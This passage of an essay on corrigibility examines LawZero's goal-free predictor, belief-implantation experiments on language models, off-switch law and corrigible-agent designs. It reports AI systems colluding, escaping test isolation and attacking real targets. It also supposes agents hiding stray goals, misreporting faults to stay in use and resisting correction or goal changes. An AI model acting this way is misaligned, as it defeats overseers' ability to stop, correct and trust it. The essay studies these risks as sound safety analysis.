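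An operator can extend the override by putting "the wire is loose" into the context of every query, since the predictor estimates the probability of $y$ given $x$ even when $x$ is unlikely. But the predictor then has to infer how something so improbable came about. It might assign a high probability to sabotage, which would change its other answers about the generator.

### Knowing when a correction is due

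Operators who retrain or override the predictor can impose a worse estimate as easily as a better one. If the predictor is usually more accurate than the operators, they will be wrong in most disagreements with it, so they need a way to identify the cases where they are right.

Philosophers have studied the closely related question of when one party should adopt another's probabilities. The simplest answer is a principle called Reflection, which Haim Gaifman and others have analysed. Under this principle, if you learn that an expert gives rain a 70% chance, you should give it 70% too. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) sets out Gaifman's result that a strong form of the principle holds only if the expert is guaranteed to be certain that its own probabilities are right.

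*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) calls an expert modest if it isn't certain that its own probabilities are the right ones. LawZero's predictor would probably be modest. The exact posterior for a question is a fixed mathematical quantity, and a network with limited computing power will often be unsure whether that quantity is, say, below 0.01. Reflection fails for a modest expert because once you suppose that its probabilities are the right ones, you are certain of something it is unsure of, so you can't share all its probabilities.

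Adam Elga and others proposed a repair called New Reflection, under which you adopt the probabilities that the expert would have after learning that its own probabilities are the right ones. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. In a version of their example, the technician thinks the wire is equally likely to be loose or sound. The predictor gives "loose" a probability of 20% if the wire is loose and 80% if it is sound. Anyone who knows this pattern can work out the truth from the predictor's answer, and so could the predictor if it learned which answer it had given. The technician therefore satisfies New Reflection, even though someone who always bet on the outcome the predictor considered more likely would lose every time.

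Their own proposal is that you defer to an expert if, for any decision, you would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with yours. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[X\mid \mathbb{E}_P[X]\ge t\big]\ge t.$$

Here $\pi$ stands for your probabilities, $P$ for the expert's, and $X$ for any quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall. If you learn that the expert's estimate of $X$ is at least $t$, yours should be at least $t$ too. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) describes the version for a single quantity, in which you trust the expert about that quantity exactly when you expect the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as yours. People can therefore defer to a predictor about drugs without deferring to it about wires.

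You can trust an expert in this sense and still improve on its answers. In an example from the forum post *Local Trust*, you think there is a 40% chance of rain, and a forecaster, Alice, knows much more about the weather. You would rather use her forecasts than your own 40% for any bet on rain. But you know that she is slightly overconfident, so when she says 75%, you lower it to 70%.

The technician is in a similar position. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the predictor has a fault affecting questions about wires, and that the wire is as likely to be loose as not if it does. Before looking, the technician should put the chance of a loose wire at

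$$0.98\times0.001+0.02\times0.5\approx1.1\%,$$

and after seeing what looks like a loose wire, at about 17%. A predictor that leaves out its own possible fault reaches only 2% from the same evidence. Neither has made an error in reasoning. At 17%, fetching the meter is clearly worthwhile, and the technician doesn't need to settle who is right before doing so.

The size of that 2% matters a lot, and operators can investigate it. If they check a thousand claims to which the predictor assigned a probability of 0.001, about one should be true, and ten would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether answers survive paraphrase and translation, and whether the predictor distinguishes "this is true" from "somebody said this". In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also argued that people can use probabilistic predictions to design experiments. Operators who distrust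 an answer could therefore ask which measurement would be most likely to change it.

These checks work best on familiar questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computing power, the predictor will very rarely be confident where the exact posterior is not. Any real predictor will still do this on some questions, which they compare to cases where a well-established theory fails in conditions nobody had tested. The exact posterior can also be wrong. Operators are most likely to need a correction on a new kind of question, where they have no track record to judge the predictor by.

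### Bad priors, misread questions and moral claims

Evidence can fairly easily correct a bad prior about wires. If the predictor starts at one in a million, five independent technicians are enough to bring the probability above 50%. No amount of evidence could raise a prior of zero, so Bengio and colleagues require every causal model in the predictor's range to start with a probability above zero.

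A bad prior about the technicians' reliability is worse. If the predictor treats them as right half the time, their reports don't change its estimate. If it treats them as usually wrong, each report of a loose wire makes a loose wire seem less likely. More reports alone can't correct this prior, so the technicians would have to give the predictor records of their earlier reports, together with measurements that show how often those reports were right.

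A predictor may correctly answer a question that nobody meant to ask. Suppose a technician asks whether a valve is open, and there is a 90% chance that it is at least slightly open and a 0.1% chance that it is fully open. A predictor that takes "open" to mean only "fully open" answers 0.1%. Replying that the valve is open may not correct the predictor, because the reply repeats the ambiguous word. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor not to rule out the intended reading without conclusive evidence. If it gave the two readings equal weight, it would answer about 45%, which would at least alert the technician to a problem. They expect the predictor to learn what words mean from many paraphrases, translations and measurements that must be consistent with one another, but they describe this as an assumption that needs testing.

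Moral claims are harder to correct because people disagree about whether they can be true. Bengio and colleagues reply that "Agent A said that torture is wrong" is true or false on any view of morality, so the predictor can learn from it. They limit their accuracy argument to claims that are definitely true or false, and they don't promise that the predictor would converge on the moral truth.

The predictor has to infer whether a statement is true only if the communication act marks it as a claim about the world. "Red is the best colour" is marked as an expression of preference instead. Someone still has to decide whether to mark "torture is wrong" as a preference too or as a claim, like "the wire is loose", and that is a large part of what philosophers disagree about.

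A doctor who thinks the predictor is wrong about a moral question can't settle it by taking a measurement. The doctor can ask a more definite question, such as whether a treatment would violate a stated principle of consent. LawZero expects the predictor to be able to estimate the answer to that kind of question. Otherwise, people have to make the moral judgement themselves and write it into the scaffold. This is easier to arrange with the predictor than with the robot in the off-switch game, which acts on its own estimate of what people want.

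### Experiments on changing what language models believe

Nobody has trained a Scientist AI that researchers could try to correct, but they have tried to change particular beliefs in language models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as an invented news event, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The researchers compared three methods:

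- Prompting: they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and used the most effective one.
- Mechanistic editing: they altered the specific parts of the network that seemed to store the fact.
- Document finetuning: they trained the model further on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used each new fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact under challenge, and whether its internal activations resembled those for things it really knew. Prompted models used the new facts but often abandoned those facts when another model argued against them over four turns. Mechanistic editing did badly on nearly all the tests. Document finetuning usually worked. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F kept that belief through long stretches of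 reasoning, even while mentioning that 350°F was the common advice.

Training implanted the absurd facts less firmly. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained a classifier to tell implanted falsehoods from truths using the model's activations. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated just before.

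Finetuning a new model for every belief is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever appears between special tags in its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions about facts it hadn't seen in training, an eight-billion-parameter model did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 other facts, and 86% after 10,000. When a user pushed back, it still gave up its new beliefs more easily than models finetuned on one fact each.

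The original 9% is low partly because when the untrained model went along with a fact, it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt. LawZero wants a predictor to treat what people tell it in roughly this way, and Sutradhar and Roger had to train the model to stop doing this.

They also found that finetuning on one fact damaged a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as an imaginary river, while training on many tagged facts left most of that ability intact. Correcting one belief can therefore make a model less accurate about unrelated things.

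Checking whether a correction has worked is also hard. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a finetuned model may be playing a role, or may hold the new belief only in some contexts. Sutradhar and Roger raised their model's scores by rewarding it for not mentioning the tags, but they warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. Anyone who retrains a predictor to fix a mistake should test the result on questions not used in the retraining.

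Since these researchers mostly implanted falsehoods, their success rates may understate how well true corrections work. A true correction should be easier to implant because it fits the rest of what a model knows. However, if a model is badly wrong about something important, many of its other beliefs may depend on the mistake. The correction would then conflict with much of what the model believes, as the inverse cube law did, and changes of that kind held up worst.

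Document finetuning, the most reliable of the three methods, works because a language model comes to believe what enough varied text asserts. LawZero wants to remove this weakness. The Scientist AI would treat 40,000 documents stating that the wire is loose as 40,000 records of somebody saying so. If it inferred that one laboratory had written them all, they might count as little more evidence than a single document, so its operators would do better to measure the wire.

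## Whether goal-free systems still need an off-switch and corrigibility research

A hospital may need to stop using a predictor for reasons unrelated to whether the predictor has goals, so the hospital needs an off-switch even if LawZero's training works perfectly. The argument that goal-free systems make corrigibility research unnecessary concerns only the separate question of whether anyone needs to research how to make the predictor accept being switched off.

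### Failures that need no goals

Suppose the predictor underestimates how often two drugs interact badly, and the pharmacy's software uses it to check every prescription. The software may approve hundreds of dangerous combinations before a doctor notices. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) describes how a language model's plausible mistakes turn into wrong payments, corrupted databases and failures that spread between services that trust one another. The paper is about agents, but an honest error can spread in the same way from a predictor to any software that acts on its answers.

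A guardrail can also work as its designers intended and still allow harm. If they defined harm as physical injury, it will approve a message that reveals a patient's HIV status to an employer. An accurate answer can be dangerous, for example by telling an attacker which electrical substation's failure would cause the longest blackout. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument.

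People who depend on a system may keep it running when they should stop it, even if the system itself has no reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hospital's predictor has a fault that would cause $50 million in damage, and a day without it would cost the hospital $1 million in cancelled operations. The expected damage from leaving it on is $500,000, so the managers leave it on. If the staff had kept up a manual procedure that cut the cost of a day's shutdown to $100,000, the managers would switch it off.

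Software can have the same effect. Many companies run a small program that restarts any service that stops responding. Unless someone configures that program to allow the shutdown, it will switch the predictor back on within seconds.

Operators may also fail to realise that they should stop a system. *AI Safety* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests left messages for one another and reached the public internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May 2026 but didn't understand its significance, and the tests continued until security monitoring led to a wider investigation on July 19. These agents had goals, but the delay of about seven weeks happened because people didn't recognise what they had seen, and a predictor's operators could make the same mistake.

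An ordinary switch is enough for all of these failures if it works and somebody presses it in time. It should be outside the system's own instructions. Wibowo and Polyzos point out that a language-model agent can lose its early safety instructions when a conversation grows longer than the model can take in. If "stop when the staff tell you to" was one of them, the agent may carry on because those words are gone.

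Stopping a system doesn't undo what it has already done, though. In another case from *AI Safety*, a user asked an agent about moving up a gym-class waiting list, and the agent removed the person at the front. The user told it to reverse this immediately, but it couldn't restore the booking. Similarly, a hospital that switches off its predictor still has to find the prescriptions that relied on it.

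### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit, all of which can be plain predictors. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some kinds of prediction, including certain assessments of how likely an individual is to commit a crime.

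The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of the oversight rules. Providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand its limits and notice when it malfunctions;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions this risk particularly for systems that, like predictors, provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. So a developer can't avoid the stop-button requirement by showing that a system has no goals.

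These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them in July. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national arrangements for governance and compliance checks.

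The same law narrows the definition of a safety component, a category that counts as high-risk in critical infrastructure. The definition now covers systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. LawZero's guardrail would seem to meet that definition if a power company used it to block dangerous commands.

American proposals target the most powerful systems. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu announced a bill that would require developers of such systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. In California, the governor's office published recommendations in November that would let the state order an immediate shutdown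 in an emergency. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), the incoming governor has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains unclear who would use an off-switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. These questions are just as hard for a predictor without goals. If a thousand hospitals use the same predictor and it makes a dangerous mistake about one drug, shutting it down everywhere could do more harm than the mistake. Research on an AI system's motives wouldn't help anyone decide whether to shut the predictor down.

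### Repairs and new versions

Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent to repair its safety measures, or at least report that they are broken, and to keep its successors correctable. A goal-free predictor won't do these things on its own, so people or other software have to.

To guard against broken switches, engineers often wire the emergency stops on factory machines so that the machine runs only while current flows through the switch. A loose wire then stops the machine, so its safety doesn't depend on anyone wanting to repair the switch. This would be a poor design for a hospital's generator, because a loose wire could cut the power during an operation. The hospital could instead have someone test the switch every month, and use a few lines of code that query the predictor every hour for the probability that the wire is loose and call a technician if it is above 1%.

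Developers can protect new versions in a similar way, by refusing to release any until people have tested that it shuts down. Covering everything a predictor helps to design is harder, because somebody has to put a stop command into every specification.

All of this depends on people remembering to do it every time. An agent like Nayebi's, which gets a separate score for keeping its off-switch usable, has a reason to repair the wire even if everyone has forgotten about it, but only an agent with goals can have that reason.

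### When both safeguards fail together

If a predictor really has no goals, it won't resist being switched off, and research on making it accept shutdown would add nothing. Anyone who thinks it needs such research as a backstop must be worried that it acquired goals during training. The two safeguards are then the training meant to keep goals out and the switch operators can use if that training fails.

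Suppose there is a 1% chance that goals have leaked in, and the switch fails in 1% of tests. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that both safeguards will fail only once in 10,000 cases. But the correct calculation is

$$\Pr(\text{leak and switch fails})=\Pr(\text{leak})\times\Pr(\text{switch fails}\mid\text{leak}),$$

and the second factor may be much higher than 1%. A predictor that has come to favour staying in use might tell its operators that it has no serious fault, and they might then leave it on. If that happens half the time, both safeguards fail in 0.5% of cases, which is fifty times the first estimate.

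Testing the off-switch more often wouldn't reveal whether a predictor would deceive its operators. A thousand tests on a predictor without goals would measure how often the wiring fails. A predictor with goals might answer honestly in a test, when nothing depends on the answer, and dishonestly when the operators are deciding whether to replace it.

The design determines how closely the two failures are connected. A predictor can make the switch fail only through people or software that use its answers, for example if operators rely on it to decide whether to press the switch, or if it is the guardrail that checks plans affecting the switch. Suppose the hospital puts the switch on separate hardware and decides when to press it using staff reports, physical measurements and a different predictor. If this reduces the chance that the switch fails after a leak from 50% to 5%, both safeguards fail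 in only 0.05% of cases.

*AI Safety* recommends something similar for monitoring agents. A separate system receives copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel, and reports to a person or an outside control. The monitor never queries the agent, changes its inputs or writes to storage that the agent can access, which makes it harder for the agent to notice the monitoring and behave differently in response. The paper describes the controls around a Scientist AI as only "partially independent", which seems right, because two monitors trained on the same data could miss the same problems.

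A language model that supervises another could also share a motive with it. The paper mentions cases in which AI systems broke safety rules to protect other AI systems, and suggests that this could come from imitating human drives. The supervisor might therefore fail for the same reason as the model it supervises. If LawZero succeeds in training a predictor that doesn't imitate people, that predictor would be a better supervisor in this respect.

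Corrigibility research is a useful backup for goal-free systems only if its methods still work after a system has acquired unintended goals. Thornley designed POST to hold even if an agent has learned the wrong goals. A method that relies on the agent caring about people would be less useful, because whatever caused the agent to acquire an unwanted goal may also have prevented it from learning to care about people.

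Developers could train LawZero's predictor to favour answers that keep people in control, but LawZero's rules forbid selecting a predictor for the effects of its answers, even when those effects are good. Such training would add a goal to protect against the possibility that the predictor has one. Most of the backstop therefore has to be outside the predictor, in the wiring, the monitoring and the rules for pressing the switch. This strongly supports the view that predictors don't need corrigibility research in the usual sense, but they do need research on detecting leaked goals and on keeping safeguards independent.

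### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, takes almost the opposite approach to LawZero. Harms would give an agent the single overriding goal of helping a particular person or group (the "principal") to understand, guide and correct it. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) sets out a research programme for training language models to have this goal.

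Such an agent would do things that a predictor leaves to people. It would repair its off-switch, because the principal's control over it depends on the switch. It would point out its own flaws and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. In one example from the paper, an agent that doesn't speak English considers learning it so that the principal can correct it in words. The agent decides to learn English at a time when this won't distract anyone, and offers to stop if the principal thinks learning it is a mistake.

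The agent would have hardly any values of its own, which leaves it open to misuse. In another example, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count this refusal as a failure because the agent is acting on something other than the principal's power to correct it. They would address such dangers by certifying principals, auditing them and holding them legally responsible, and by adding technical limits that no command can override. An agent that cared about those limits would have a second goal, so it seems better to enforce them from outside.

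Potham and Harms hypothesize that corrigibility may reinforce itself. An agent that is almost corrigible might help its principal make it more corrigible, which would correct small training mistakes over time. A small model shows when this could hold.

Suppose the agent gives a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ to the principal's control and a weight of $\varepsilon$ to some stray goal that it picked up in training. The principal proposes a change that would remove the stray goal. From the agent's point of view, the change raises the principal's control by 1 and costs the stray goal $V$. The agent helps with it if $(1-\varepsilon)\times1>\varepsilon V$, or

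$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{1+V}.$$

If $V$ is 49, the agent helps as long as the stray goal has less than 2% of the weight. At 1% it reports the problem and assists with the repair, but at 3% it does better by hiding the stray goal. With a more ambitious stray goal, where $V$ is 999, the agent helps only if the weight is below 0.1%. The claim is therefore true in this model for agents that are close enough to corrigible, but how close they have to be depends on how much the repair would set back the stray goal.

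This is still better than a nearly goal-free predictor, which places no value on being corrected. When resisting correction has no downside, such a predictor has nothing to counteract even a tiny stray goal that favors resisting.

The model also assumes that the agent understands control correctly. Suppose training taught it to measure the principal's control by the number of settings the principal can change. If the principal finds 400 settings confusing and wants to remove all but ten, the agent would see this as a severe loss of control and argue against it, believing that it was acting in the principal's interest. It might well also resist having its concept of control corrected, because the new concept would be worse by its own measure. Self-correction would then lead it towards a mistaken idea of corrigibility, however little weight it gave to stray goals.

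Harms has conceded that almost-corrigible systems might become less corrigible over time rather than more, and doesn't know which tendency would be stronger. One of the training methods that Potham and Harms propose would reward a model according to a formal measure of corrigibility, but Harms's first attempt at such a measure failed.

Their programme would train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters and check whether corrigible behaviour persists as the models become more capable. A more direct test of the hypothesis would give several copies of a model stray goals of different strengths, then offer each copy a chance to help remove its stray goal. If the hypothesis is right, the copies with weak stray goals should help and the rest should not. Researchers would also need copies with a slightly wrong concept of control.

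### Combining predictors with corrigible agents

Some recent designs use prediction to make an agent accept correction. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) converts almost any goal into a version that allows updates. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent updates without penalty, then chooses actions based on those predictions.

Suppose a warehouse robot gets a reward of 10 if it does its work and keeps its present goal. There is a 50% chance that its developers will change its goal, after which its work would be worth only 2 by its present standards. It can block the change, but this takes time and reduces its reward to 9. An ordinary agent expects $0.5\times10+0.5\times2=6$ from working and 9 from blocking, so it blocks the change. Hudson's agent scores both actions as if the change were already prevented without any effort by the agent.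 Working then scores 10 and blocking scores 9, so it works and doesn't block the change.

The agent also has to be myopic, meaning it picks each action for that action's own score and not to get higher scores later. Hudson shows that goals built this way give an agent reason to let people override it mid-action and not to deliberately modify itself. These goals led to corrigible behaviour in tests in simple grid worlds and with language models that received the goal in their prompts. Hudson also reports that the transformation doesn't sacrifice performance, which would be an important advantage over POST if it holds for large systems.

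In the warehouse example, though, the score gives the robot no credit for repairing a broken update channel. If the repair takes any time, the robot scores lower than it would by working, so somebody else would have to look after the channel. The loose wire in utility indifference is a similar problem.

An honest predictor could supply the forecasts that Hudson's agent needs. It could also help estimate the scores that Nayebi's agent relies on, for example by judging whether a statement is true or an action is irreversible, without preferring any particular answer. Nobody has yet built a system that combines such a predictor with either agent, and one based on Nayebi's agent would be limited to the short time horizon that Nayebi's theorem for longer tasks requires.

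*AI Safety* sets out the most complete combined architecture. Besides the scaffold, the predictor and the independent checks, the architecture has a software layer called the harness, which controls what the agent can access. The harness can allow an action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. This gives the system several ways of stopping that don't depend on the agent's motives, and the design doesn't try to make the agent want correction.

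The incidents in that paper suggest why motives still matter. Anthropic told agents that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One older model kept attacking its target after recognising that the target was probably real, while a newer model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. In both cases, the isolation had already failed, and the model's own behaviour was the only safeguard left.

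A predictor behind a harness and a corrigible agent could complement each other. The agent would look for broken safety measures and repair them, while the predictor would estimate whether a proposed repair could reduce people's control. The combination would still fail if both had learned the same mistaken idea of control, so it would help to train them separately, on different data.

### Whether the research is worth its cost

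Part of the case against corrigibility research for predictors is that it takes time researchers could spend studying whether a predictor has learned goals. Agents that accept correction may also do less useful work, a loss called the safety tax. And if Thorstad is right that widespread resistance to shutdown is unlikely, much of the research would address a small problem.

For a developer who plans to build only predictors, the chance that both safeguards fail is the chance that a predictor develops goals anyway times the chance that the off-switch then fails. Halving either one halves the risk, so the developer should work on whichever is easier to halve. For now, this probably means training small predictors and searching them for goals, because nobody has measured how often goals appear and the answer affects every later decision. Moving the off-switch to separate hardware also takes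 little effort. Years of theoretical work on agents' preferences would be hard to justify for this purpose alone.

In the field as a whole, however, developers are already selling agents, and the people who run them give them goals on purpose. The chance of a "leak" in such a system is effectively 100%, and work on keeping goals out of predictors doesn't reduce it. Whether the agent lets people stop it then depends entirely on the second factor, which corrigibility research tries to improve. Predictors can help as guardrails, but only for developers who choose to use them.

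This is the strongest reason for continuing the research, and it doesn't require doubting LawZero's training. But the research only helps if someone adopts the results. A company that won't accept the drawbacks of a guardrail may not accept those of a corrigible agent either, so Hudson's claim about performance is worth testing on capable models. A hospital that only wants answers from its predictor can leave this research to others, but LawZero can't because it hopes to turn its predictor into an agent.
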